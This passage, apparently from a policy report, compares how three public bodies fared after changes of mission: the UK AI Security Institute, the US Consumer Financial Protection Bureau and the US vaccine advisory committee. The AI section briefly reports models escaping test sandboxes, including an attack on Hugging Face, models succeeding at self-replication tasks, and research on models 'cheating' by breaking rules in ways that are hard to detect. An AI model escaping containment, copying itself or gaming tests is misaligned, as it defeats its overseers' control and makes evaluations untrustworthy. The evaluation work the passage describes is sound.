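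Kyle had better arguments. He pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Testing some of these requires access to secret information, whereas outside researchers can look for bias in any model once it is on sale. He also told the institute to test models from every country, whether or not their developers release them openly. His claim that the change matched public expectations was weaker because he offered no evidence of what the public expected.

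The change may also have been meant to avoid conflict with Washington. Trump had returned to office a month earlier, and his administration would soon describe the safety regime it inherited as censorship. Britain's institute depends on American companies, and avoiding work on speech and bias gives Washington less to object to. No document confirms that this influenced Kyle, and the change did not protect the institute's access when the White House intervened in September 2026.

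Critics objected to both what Kyle removed and what he added. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, welcomed fast action on crime but complained that attention to bias had been "explicitly cut out". He feared that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute would go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory as a move towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities are themselves a threat to national security.

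Rost makes a more abstract objection. He argues that the renaming made it harder in practice for people to challenge decisions that affect them, because it took civil-society concerns out of the institute's scope. He rates the institute "strained" on this point, and presents the rating as one analyst's judgement.

In 2023 DSIT listed several ways the institute might exchange information with the public, such as supporting a process for academics and ordinary people to report harms from AI systems, or helping to create a panel of experts from different countries and disciplines. These were only possibilities, so affected groups did not lose a working service when the mission changed, but they did lose grounds for asking the institute to act. In 2024 a charity could cite the founding paper if it asked the institute to test whether a new model gives worse advice to some ethnic groups. Since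 2025 officials have been able to reply that the question is out of scope.

### What the institute published

The institute published the Frontier AI Trends Report, its largest publication of 2025, ten months after the renaming. The report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). According to Rost, models could complete some cybersecurity tasks that would normally need a professional with more than ten years' experience. They also succeeded more than 60% of the time on benchmark tasks related to copying themselves, although the institute thought real-world self-replication remained unlikely. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials stressed that signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments.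 The report gave aggregated results, which show trends but are of little use to someone deciding whether to buy a particular model.

Several publications in 2026 examined what AI agents can do without a person guiding each step. In March the AI Security Institute described testing seven language models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. The test measured how far each model could get through a long, multi-stage attack. Testing a whole sequence is more informative than testing each skill separately, because an agent that can complete every step in isolation may still fail to complete them in sequence.

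A week later the institute introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the sealed test environments meant to contain them, and shared some early results. The benchmark did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face that July, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, but it shows that a public body was working on this specific danger four months before the first famous case.

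In April the institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Britain planned to publish advice on evaluating models at a meeting of AI security institutes in July. Foreign governments could read about the Mythos evaluation two months before officials in Washington told the American centre to stop publishing its own evaluations.

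The institute has also studied what it calls cheating, when a model acts outside its task or breaks rules it was given. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the research suggests that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, particularly in cybersecurity. Cheating could also affect the institute's other results, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may score well without being good at the task. Testers have to read the record of what the model did to find out whether it cheated.

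On November 30 the government released *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Outsiders cannot check this judgement about the future the way they could check a test. But few governments publish such a bleak assessment by their own experts, and it concerns a risk that critics of the new name might have expected the institute to neglect. The letter also fits poorly with the retreat from catastrophic risk that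 Seth and Sankarapu saw in the renaming.

### Staff, money and access

The institute has grown since its early days, though the available counts are hard to compare. Its third progress report listed 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year, and its early account of its approach to evaluations mentioned partnerships with 22 organisations. Transformer reported that by July 2026 the institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which would mean at least 100 if the rough estimate of 33 for the American centre is right. Part of the apparent growth may come from counting all staff rather than only researchers.

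Two estimates of the British institute's funding imply a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times the American centre's, while WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The multiples differ because Transformer includes the American centre's loan, for a total of about $15 million, and the other comparison uses only the $10 million from Congress. The Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped American centre would need about as much as the British budget.

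That money was not a reward for the renaming, because Sunak's government had already put an initial £100 million into the taskforce and promised to continue its 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The £100 million also covered the taskforce's work on public services, so comparing it with the present budget does not show that ministers made a cut.

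The institute still had access to models after it was renamed, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of British testing in 2025 showed. But in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

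The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that unnamed sources told Politico the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The institute confirmed part of this in a published letter, which said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* goes further than Politico, saying the administration blocked access for all foreign testing bodies.

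On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that after weeks of work with the American government and the companies, the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say whether it had received Mythos 5.1. The institute had lost access for reasons that had little to do with its name, its budget or the quality of its work, and it regained at least some of that access through diplomacy. This matters for the argument that a converted body is worth keeping for its relationships with companies, because a third party was able to interrupt relationships that both sides wanted.

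### Why more of its work stayed public

| | British institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | None | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Annual funding | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus a loan |
| Leadership in 2026 | Two directors by November | One director removed, another resigned, an acting head since July |
| Senior links | Technology chief advised the prime minister | Officials asked to report informally to a White House office |
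| Publication | Continued | Assessments of American models halted in June |
| Promotional duties | None in the 2025 announcement | Opposing foreign rules on American companies |

The legal position is nearly the same in both countries, so it can't explain the difference between the two bodies. Ministers created the British institute by decision and could close it, rename it again or tell it to stop publishing without a vote in Parliament. Companies in both countries cooperate voluntarily. A statute might still protect a body better than goodwill does, but neither body has one, so comparing them can't test that.

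Money probably explains the quantity and depth of the British work, but not why the work is public. The American centre published technical reports on a much smaller budget until officials told it to stop. With eight times the money, it would have produced more reports but still been unable to publish them.

Leadership and links to other departments are harder to tell apart, because in Britain some of the same people provide both. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer reported that in September 2025 the institute took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A year later Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to an AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).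 Transformer also credits the institute with feeding its findings into regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre. It would be difficult to say whether ministers listen to the institute because its work is good or because Leung also advises the government.

The British institute kept publishing after it moved closer to the intelligence agencies, so a security mission is evidently compatible with some openness. This counts against the fear, common among critics of both renamings, that closer ties to security agencies would bring secrecy. The institute may still have withheld findings without outsiders knowing.

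Political support is the strongest explanation for publication, but it comes close to restating the question. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, asked the institute to publish its November letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He used the letter to argue for an international agreement on AI at the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. This is at least partly what Boswell calls a substantiating use, since expert findings lend authority to a policy the prime minister wants. But Burnham can take only part of the credit, because publication was already normal when he took office. The Trends Report and the evaluations of March and April had all appeared by then.

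The evidence shows that the British institute published because its government let it, while the American centre stopped because its government did not. It is less certain why the two governments behaved differently. One explanation that gets too little attention is that each government may tolerate frankness most easily about other countries' products. Apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, the companies Britain tests are mostly foreign, and a damaging report about an American model does British industry little harm. The American centre's most prominent report after the June halt was also about a foreign model, from a Chinese company. If this explanation is right, a British institute with a large domestic AI industry to protect might look more like the American one, and Britain's record is weaker evidence of good institutional design than its admirers think.

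### Influence without power

The institute has influence, but only through persuasion. Burnham repeated its warning to a parliamentary committee, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair himself, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. No one has reported the American centre getting similar attention from the president. But the British institute can't require a company to hand over a model, change it or delay its release. Rost rates it "failing" on corrigibility (outside authority to correct or stop a system) but thinks its published reports make its accountability adequate.

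Publication also doesn't guarantee that Parliament can question the people who write the reports. On September 7 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the directors, to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July and had waited almost two months without confirmation. The delay may only reflect a busy office in the summer, but a body with a statutory duty to report to Parliament would have found it harder to let the request wait.

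A statute would have helped less with the access problem. Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but a company facing both that law and a conflicting request from the White House might delay its British launch. A law could certainly have obliged the institute to tell Parliament promptly when a company refuses access. Rost had pointed out that no such duty exists, and in September a newspaper brought the refusal to wider attention.

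Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie was still urging the government to deliver it. Narayan said in October that ministers would legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

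An abolitionist could use this delay as an argument. A government with a respected institute can respond to each alarming incident by mentioning its scientists, as Narayan's speech did. Even though the testing is excellent, it would give false assurance if it took the place of rules. But there is no evidence that ministers would have legislated sooner without the institute, and there is some evidence that its work keeps up the pressure on them. After the Hugging Face attack, a letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI, and the institute's research on cheating contributed to calls for companies to slow down. The institute's public findings give people outside government evidence to use, which is the main reason abolition would be harder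 to argue for in Britain than in the United States.

### What the change cost

The strongest complaint about the renaming is that Kyle dropped bias from the work of the one British public body with regular access to unreleased models. The founding paper noted that few private organisations evaluated the most advanced models, that companies did most of this testing themselves, and that outsiders could not verify the results. This applied to testing for bias as much as to testing for cyberattacks. A university can test a model after release, when changing it is expensive and millions of people may already be asking it about job applications or benefits. The institute could have raised problems with the developer before release.

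Adding bias work would also have had drawbacks. Staff would have had less time to test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, and arguments over what counts as bias could have drawn the institute into party politics. A government could reasonably choose the narrower remit for these reasons. But with a budget of more than $80 million, the institute could have afforded a small team to work on bias, and Kyle never said that money was the obstacle.

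Two jobs appear to have gone to nobody. One is testing the most advanced models for bias and discrimination before their release. Kyle said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies, and through work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not describe either as a programme for testing unreleased frontier models, and no other public body is known to have taken on this testing. Regulators can still act against an employer or lender whose use of AI discriminates, but only once someone has been harmed.

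The other is a way for the public to report harm. Rost found no effective system for reporting AI incidents in Britain in early 2026, and in October the government was still considering one. Polo warned that it might cover operators of essential services that suffer an incident, but not AI companies. Someone whom a chatbot had misled or treated unfairly would have no obvious way to use it.

It is less clear what happened to privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy, which were also in the 2023 remit. The announcement doesn't list any of them among the subjects to drop, and some, such as manipulation, fit easily under security. Jobs and the environment, which the critic in UKAuthority also raised, were never among the institute's evaluation priorities, so the renaming did not remove them. A minister could return bias testing to the institute without a vote in Parliament, just as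 Kyle could remove it without one.

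## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: redirected, revived, then cut

No government has yet tried to restore a converted AI institute to its original work, so evidence on whether a later government could do so has to come from older bodies. One is the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An official who had wanted to abolish it took charge in 2017 and redirected it, the Biden administration restored its old work from 2021, and since February 2025 the second Trump administration has tried to stop most of that work.

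### The statute and the money

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. It writes rules for lenders, inspects banks with more than $10 billion in assets and many nonbank lenders, sues companies, and handles public complaints. It has returned more than $21 billion to consumers and received 3 million complaints in 2024, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026).

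Most federal agencies need Congress to fund them each year, but the bureau does not. Its director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its own earnings (National Law Review, *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*). The law caps the transfer. Congress also gave the director a five-year term and allowed the president to dismiss the director only for serious failings. These arrangements were meant to protect the bureau from hostile politicians, but they depend heavily on the director wanting the bureau to work.

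### Mulvaney's changes, from November 2017

Mick Mulvaney became acting head of the bureau in November 2017, after its first director, Richard Cordray, resigned, and also stayed on as Trump's budget director. As a congressman, Mulvaney had called the bureau a joke and supported a bill to abolish it.

He soon revised the bureau's mission. Its standard description of itself now included addressing "outdated, unnecessary, or unduly burdensome regulations", and in its February 2018 strategic plan the bureau promised to carry out its statutory responsibilities but "go no further". In January 2018 he asked the Federal Reserve for no new money, saying that the bureau's $177 million reserve would cover the $145 million it expected to spend that quarter. This was mostly a gesture, since he asked for money again the next quarter.

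The effect on enforcement was larger. Mulvaney dropped a lawsuit against four online payday lenders and announced no new enforcement action until April 2018, when the bureau and another regulator fined Wells Fargo $1 billion. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, counted 11 public enforcement cases in 2018, about 80% fewer than in the peak year of 2015. The comparison with 2015 is somewhat unfair to Mulvaney, because the number had started to fall before he arrived.

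He froze hiring and let people leave rather than laying them off in large numbers, and the staff shrank from roughly 1,700 in 2017 to a little under 1,500 in 2019. This was a conversion, since the bureau kept its legal powers but its leaders used them less.

### How long the revival took

Case numbers began to recover under Trump. Kathy Kraninger, whom the Senate confirmed as director in December 2018, lifted the hiring freeze, and in 2020, her last full year, the bureau announced 48 enforcement actions. Many were small, and several concerned misleading mortgage adverts mailed to veterans, but the bureau brought more cases that year than in any single year under Biden's appointees.

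Biden replaced the bureau's leadership on his first day in office, January 20, 2021. Kraninger resigned at his request, and he put Dave Uejio, who already worked at the bureau, in charge. Within days, Uejio told staff to prioritise relief for people in financial trouble during the pandemic. A permanent director, Rohit Chopra, did not take office until October.

Biden could do this only because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that the president may dismiss the director at will. The bureau's supporters had opposed that decision. Kraninger's term ran until December 2023, so under the original statute she could have stayed for most of Biden's presidency. Protection from dismissal shields directors who are hostile to the bureau's mission as well as those who support it, and in this case it would have delayed the bureau's revival by almost three years. The same ruling let Trump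 remove Chopra in 2025, well before his term ended.

Staff and case numbers took longer to recover. The staff passed its 2017 level only in the second half of Biden's term, and numbered about 1,723 before the 2025 cuts. The bureau brought roughly 20 enforcement actions a year in 2021 and 2022, and 29 in 2023, about half the 2015 peak. The case counts understate the recovery, because a single order against Wells Fargo in December 2022 was worth $3.7 billion.

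On these figures, the bureau got a new head in a day and a permanent director in nine months, but took two to three years to rebuild its staff. That left it a year or two at full strength before the next hostile administration. When governments alternate, a revived body may spend much of its time recovering, though defenders of a converted body tend to picture revival as a return to normal.

### The attempt to stop the work

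The second conversion began much faster. On February 3, 2025, the acting director ordered staff to stop enforcement. Five days later his successor, Russell Vought, who was also the budget director, ordered them to stop inspections too, and on February 10 he told them to stop all work. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the bureau's inspector general, found that staff recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave in one two-week period, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees being on leave for the full two weeks.

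The bureau also dismissed 182 probationary and temporary employees and moved to cancel nearly all of its 525 contracts. A staff union sued on February 9. In March, federal judges ordered the bureau to take the dismissed employees back, and one of the judges, Amy Berman Jackson in Washington, issued an injunction against mass layoffs.

An appeals court loosened the injunction on April 11, allowing the bureau to dismiss employees it had individually assessed and found unnecessary for its statutory work. Six days later the bureau sent dismissal notices to more than 1,400 of its roughly 1,620 employees. Jackson suspended the notices the next day, pending a decision on whether the bureau had made the assessments.

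An appeals panel sided 2-1 with the administration in August 2025, but the full court set that decision aside in December and reheard the case in February 2026. In March the administration proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). On June 19 the full court refused to let the layoffs begin and sent the new plan back to Jackson.

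She has not ruled on it. On July 10 she paused the question at both sides' request so that a new director could decide whether to pursue the plan, according to Mondaq's *CFPB And NTEU Jointly Seek, And Obtain, Stay Of Litigation*. Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, is a former bureau official who now works at the bank Capital One. The Senate banking committee approved him 13 to 11 in September, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB*, but the full Senate had not voted by October. If it has not confirmed anyone by January 3, 2027, both sides must tell the judge the next day whether they want the pause to continue. The injunction stays in force until then.

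But the bureau has been shrinking anyway. In March 2026 it employed 1,174 people, about a third fewer than the 1,723 it had before the cuts. In May it said it would move all its staff to Washington. Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, called the move likely to drive resignations. About 200 regional employees had left by October, when the bureau shelved the plan for the remaining 450 or so, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Won't Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*. Unless it hired replacements, the bureau now has fewer than 1,000 people. The injunction prevented mass dismissals, but it could not stop people from quitting because they found the job intolerable or would have had to move across the country to keep it.

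### What the courts protected

The union argues that because Congress required by statute that the bureau exist and do certain things, the president cannot in effect abolish it by emptying it. Jackson found that this argument would probably succeed. Her injunction also bars the bureau from destroying its records, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*. A later director will need the files on old investigations.

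The courts have also protected the bureau's funding. The Federal Reserve's interest costs had exceeded its income, and in November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Fed therefore had no "earnings" to transfer. Vought adopted this reading and declined to request funds. Three district judges have since rejected it, holding that "earnings" means revenue before expenses. The most recent, Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled on September 25, 2026 that the director has a duty to request the money. She was also the first to find that refusing violated the Constitution's separation of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

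Specific statutory duties survived better than general ones. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the bureau to run a unit that collects and responds to consumer complaints. The bureau gave a contractor notice that its work on the complaints call centre would end, but withdrew the notice the next day. In early March 2025 the bureau's chief legal officer told staff that they could and should do any work the law required, and they went back to answering complaints. Even so, nobody had passed complaints on to companies for more than two weeks in February. In June 2026 about 17,100 complaints were waiting for staff to route them by hand.

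### What the courts could not make officials do

The act does not specify how many inspections or investigations the bureau must carry out. The Federal Reserve OIG's figures show how much discretion that leaves the bureau.

| | Before the stop-work orders | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 planned for 2026, plus 14 paused ones that staff could resume |
| Monitoring between inspections | 559 institutions in 2024 | None started or resumed by January 2026 |
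| Investigations | 80 under way | Two opened between February 2025 and January 2026 |
| Lawsuits | 26 in progress | 18 dismissed, one abandoned to other plaintiffs, seven continued |
| Staff travel | About $500,000 a month | About $2,500 a month from March to September 2025 |

Over the 13 months to January 2026 the bureau spent about $484 million on salaries and benefits. Courts could preserve the posts, which kept revival possible, but they could not make Vought give the staff much to do. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument In National Treasury Employees Union* describes how the government's lawyers argued in February 2026 that Congress had prescribed no staffing levels, so the agency's leaders were entitled to decide on staff and resources. Even if the government loses on layoffs, the same reasoning applies to most decisions about which companies to investigate.

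Aiken's ruling has a similar limit. The director must ask for money, but the statute lets him decide how much is reasonably necessary. A director who wanted a small bureau could ask for a small sum, and a judge would then have to decide whether that sum was unreasonable, which is much harder than deciding whether he may ask for nothing.

Courts also cannot protect the bureau from Congress. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on its funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs. Vought had warned that the bureau would run out of money in late 2026, but its chief financial officer told the court in July 2026 that it could keep its current staff indefinitely, partly because so many people had left. He called the earlier payroll unsustainable under the new cap. A friendly president in 2029 would therefore probably need a vote in Congress to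 restore the old staff, whereas Biden did not need one in 2021. In September 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would go further by making the bureau depend on annual appropriations, according to the National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations*.

### A case of false assurance

Salon's *The Trump administration's plan for protecting consumers?* (2026), an investigation by ProPublica, describes how the bureau handled one of its remaining cases. Bilt, a company whose credit cards people use to pay rent and mortgages, had mishandled a transition and left customers confused and under financial stress. In July 2026 Vought told Congress that the bureau had contacted Bilt, which had fixed the problem before any adversarial process began. The bureau also published a statement that information from Bilt "appears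 to show" the company was "back on track". Two weeks after Vought's testimony, Bilt cardholders received mistaken debt-collection notices and their credit scores fell.

This is close to the false assurance that abolitionists worry about. The bureau, which had a reputation for toughness, told people that a problem was under control, apparently on the company's word. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the bureau's old methods could have caught the second failure, although these officials have an interest in defending those methods. Nobody has shown that the statement made customers or state regulators less careful. Closing the bureau was also not the only remedy, since it could have inspected the company or said nothing.

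### The administration's case against the old bureau

Vought and his colleagues say they are correcting a regulator that had exceeded its role. Vought accused the old bureau of "thuggery". The bureau's general counsel, Victoria Dorfman, told the inspector general that it had chased headlines with "dubious legal theories and extortionate penalties", according to Mondaq's *Inspector General Releases Report On Impact Of CFPB Cutbacks*. She said it would now concentrate on actual harm to consumers and on getting them relief quickly. In an April 2025 memo, the bureau gave top priority to fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and to protecting military families.

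Some of this is reasonable. When a regulator sues on a novel theory, a company can face penalties for conduct it had no clear reason to think illegal, so writing a rule first is fairer. Elections are also supposed to change an agency's priorities, and Chopra had changed them too. Supporters of the old bureau who welcomed Chopra's discretion can't easily object in principle to Vought's.

But the argument supports dropping particular cases, not stopping all inspections at once or trying to dismiss about 87% of the bureau's staff. Dorfman said the pause gave the new leaders time to review the work, but the first dismissals came only a day after Vought told everyone to stop work. Trump and Vought have also said they want to close the bureau, so their account of reforming it deserves some scepticism.

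### How far the comparison with the US AI centre goes

The bureau's first revival is good evidence for the defenders' claim that a body left in place can later be revived, at least if it is in the same legal position. Biden needed no new law, the bureau still had its enforcement powers, it received money on request, and the first acting director of the revival came from its own staff.

The US AI centre has no statute, independent funding or enforcement powers. If a Commerce secretary closed it, its staff could not argue, as the bureau's union does, that Congress had required their office to exist. It is unclear who could bring such a case. Even in the litigation over the bureau and other agencies, an appeals court threw out one suit over dismissed probationary staff because the states that brought it lacked standing. The states that won in Oregon had argued that they rely on the bureau's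 complaints and data to protect their own consumers, but few states could yet argue that they rely on unpublished tests of AI models in the same way.

The centre's weak legal position has one advantage. It has no statutory cap for a hostile Congress to lower and no protected director for a later president to wait out, so a friendly Commerce secretary could change its leadership and orders within days. Finding people to carry out those orders would be harder. After Mulvaney's hiring freeze, the bureau still had more than 1,400 employees who knew the work, while the AI centre has about 33, according to a rough estimate from its budget.

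## The US vaccine advisory committee after its members were replaced

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed every member of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. His replacements used the committee's authority to weaken earlier recommendations, whereas Mulvaney and Vought had mostly left the consumer bureau's powers unused. ACIP's recommendations had legal force and doctors had long respected the committee, so it is a good test of whether people keep believing a body after its mission has changed.

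### How a recommendation becomes coverage

The committee has advised on vaccines since 1964. Its working groups review the evidence, its members vote in public on recommendations, and the CDC's director adopts, changes or rejects them. The recommendations are formally only advice, but several federal laws refer to the committee by name. The government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) lists these laws. Most private health plans must pay in full for the vaccines the committee recommends. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must also cover them, and veterans' benefits follow the committee's schedule.

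The committee has the most control over Vaccines for Children, a federal programme that provides free vaccines to children whose families might not be able to afford them. Since 1993 the committee has decided which vaccines the programme covers, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). About half of American children are eligible, according to KSL's *Respiratory virus season has arrived. Flu, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines are available*.

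The recommendations affect more than insurance. In some states, pharmacists may give only the vaccines the committee has recommended. The CDC's schedule also helps determine when federal law shields doctors from lawsuits over vaccine injuries. The US AI centre's findings are not binding and have no comparable legal effect.

### The dismissals and the changed recommendations

Kennedy dismissed the 17 members on June 9, 2025. In a Wall Street Journal article that day, he presented the decision as a way to restore public trust in vaccines. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Tirrell and Christensen, 2026, *CDC vaccine advisory committee meeting canceled for next week*).

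Kennedy thought the old committee was giving false assurance. Conflicts of interest are a reasonable worry when a committee's votes oblige insurers to cover a product. But members already had to disclose their ties to industry, and Kennedy could have tightened those rules or removed particular members. He announced the first replacements two days after the dismissals. He also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups, saying the societies were special interest groups.

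The new members made three disputed changes in 2025:

- In June they voted that manufacturers should stop using thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, in flu vaccines.
- In September they ended the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines for adults and children. They left the choice to "shared clinical decision-making", in which doctor and patient decide case by case and vaccination is no longer the default.
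- In December they voted 8–3 for individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccines, including the dose at birth, for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

The largest change came on January 5, 2026, when the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. President Trump had told the health department to compare the American schedule with those of other countries, and O'Neill cited discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. The comparison was reasonable, but O'Neill did not consult the committee, even though Kennedy had by then chosen every member. Kennedy had bypassed the old committee too, in May 2025, when he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. Controlling the committee was useful to the government, but the government was willing to act without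 it.

### The March 2026 ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy in Boston suspended O'Neill's changes, the disputed votes and 13 of the committee's 15 appointments. The ruling is preliminary, but it put the childhood vaccine schedule of June 2024 back into effect, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

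Murphy held that O'Neill could not rewrite the vaccine schedule alone, because Congress had tied so many benefits to the committee's recommendations. The government had claimed almost unlimited discretion. Murphy asked its lawyer whether a court could review a recommendation to get a shot that causes measles, and the lawyer said no.

Murphy assessed the appointments under a law that requires advisory committees to have a fairly balanced membership. Choosing members used to take about two years and included a broad call for candidates. Kennedy's first selections took less than four months. Murphy examined 13 members and found that nine appeared to lack the necessary expertise in vaccines. He relied mostly on short biographies from the committee's website, because the government had submitted almost nothing else about their qualifications.

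He nevertheless suspended all 13, including four he had not found unqualified, because he thought the selection process had tainted the whole committee. This is the weakest part of the order. Woodward and Zorn argue that he should not have suspended any appointments, because the committee's recommendations have no legal effect until the CDC's director adopts them. At an appeal hearing on October 6, Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

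The government appealed only the block on appointments, so the old schedule would remain in force even if the government won. The committee has too few members to vote, and in November it still could not meet. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that Kennedy wanted the committee back at work but expected any new members to face another lawsuit. This account comes from tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, a post from Children's Health Defense, which has also appealed the ruling.

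Not everyone on Kennedy's side accepts the explanation. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri, a lawyer who opposes the paediatricians' suit, points out that the health department never asked for the order to be put on hold and could have appointed a new committee at any time. The department is taking nominations until December 31, 2026. But even if Kennedy appoints new members lawfully, they might not do the committee's old work, because a charter issued in June narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on alternative ways to prevent disease.

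### Who stopped relying on the committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule on August 19, 2025, ten weeks after the dismissals. The new members had not yet voted on COVID-19 or hepatitis B vaccines, so the academy was reacting mainly to Kennedy's earlier decisions and to the people he had appointed. In January 2026 the academy published an updated schedule. The American Medical Association and the national societies of family doctors, obstetricians and infectious-disease specialists endorsed it, according to HealthDay's *AAP Issues Updated Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (2026).

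By autumn 2026, doctors also had a substitute for the committee's reviews of evidence. The Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, worked with the American Medical Association to review new research on flu, COVID-19 and RSV (a respiratory virus) vaccines. The project published its search methods so that others could check how it reached its conclusions. Four medical societies used the review in their recommendations for the season, according to PhillyVoice's *Who should get flu, COVID or RSV shots this fall?* (2026). The CDC instead told people to follow the previous year's guidance on flu and COVID-19.

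AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, says its members will continue until the end of 2027 to pay in full for all vaccines the committee has recommended, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. By December 2025, eight states required the insurers they regulate to cover vaccines beyond the federal minimum. Those laws do not apply to employers that insure their own staff, whose plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work.

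Informed audiences therefore lost trust within months. At a medical conference in autumn 2026, Demetre Daskalakis, the chief medical officer of a New York health centre, advised doctors to check the CDC's webpages against other sources before believing them. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* reports that Dorit Reiss, a vaccine expert, thinks confidence in the committee's independence is so damaged that it may not return to its old way of working without major changes. If so, a later government would have to do more than appoint better members.

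The behaviour of doctors and insurers is much weaker evidence of what parents believe. PBS News' *Top U.S. doctors offer updated flu and COVID vaccine recommendations* (2026) reports that the medical societies hoped their joint guidelines would ease confusion caused by the administration's changing advice. Though different from false assurance, confusion can also do harm, because a parent who can't tell which experts to believe may put off a vaccination.

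Outside experts can also be wrong or have interests of their own. Kennedy called the paediatricians' schedule "corporate-friendly", and Siri calls their academy a trade association that protects its members' profits. The American College of Physicians published the societies' announcement of the March ruling as *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). The announcement said the ruling overturned Kennedy's May 2025 directive, but Murphy had declined to block it. Parents and doctors have more reason to trust a review whose methods they can inspect than one that relies on its sponsors' reputation.

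### Who remained bound by it

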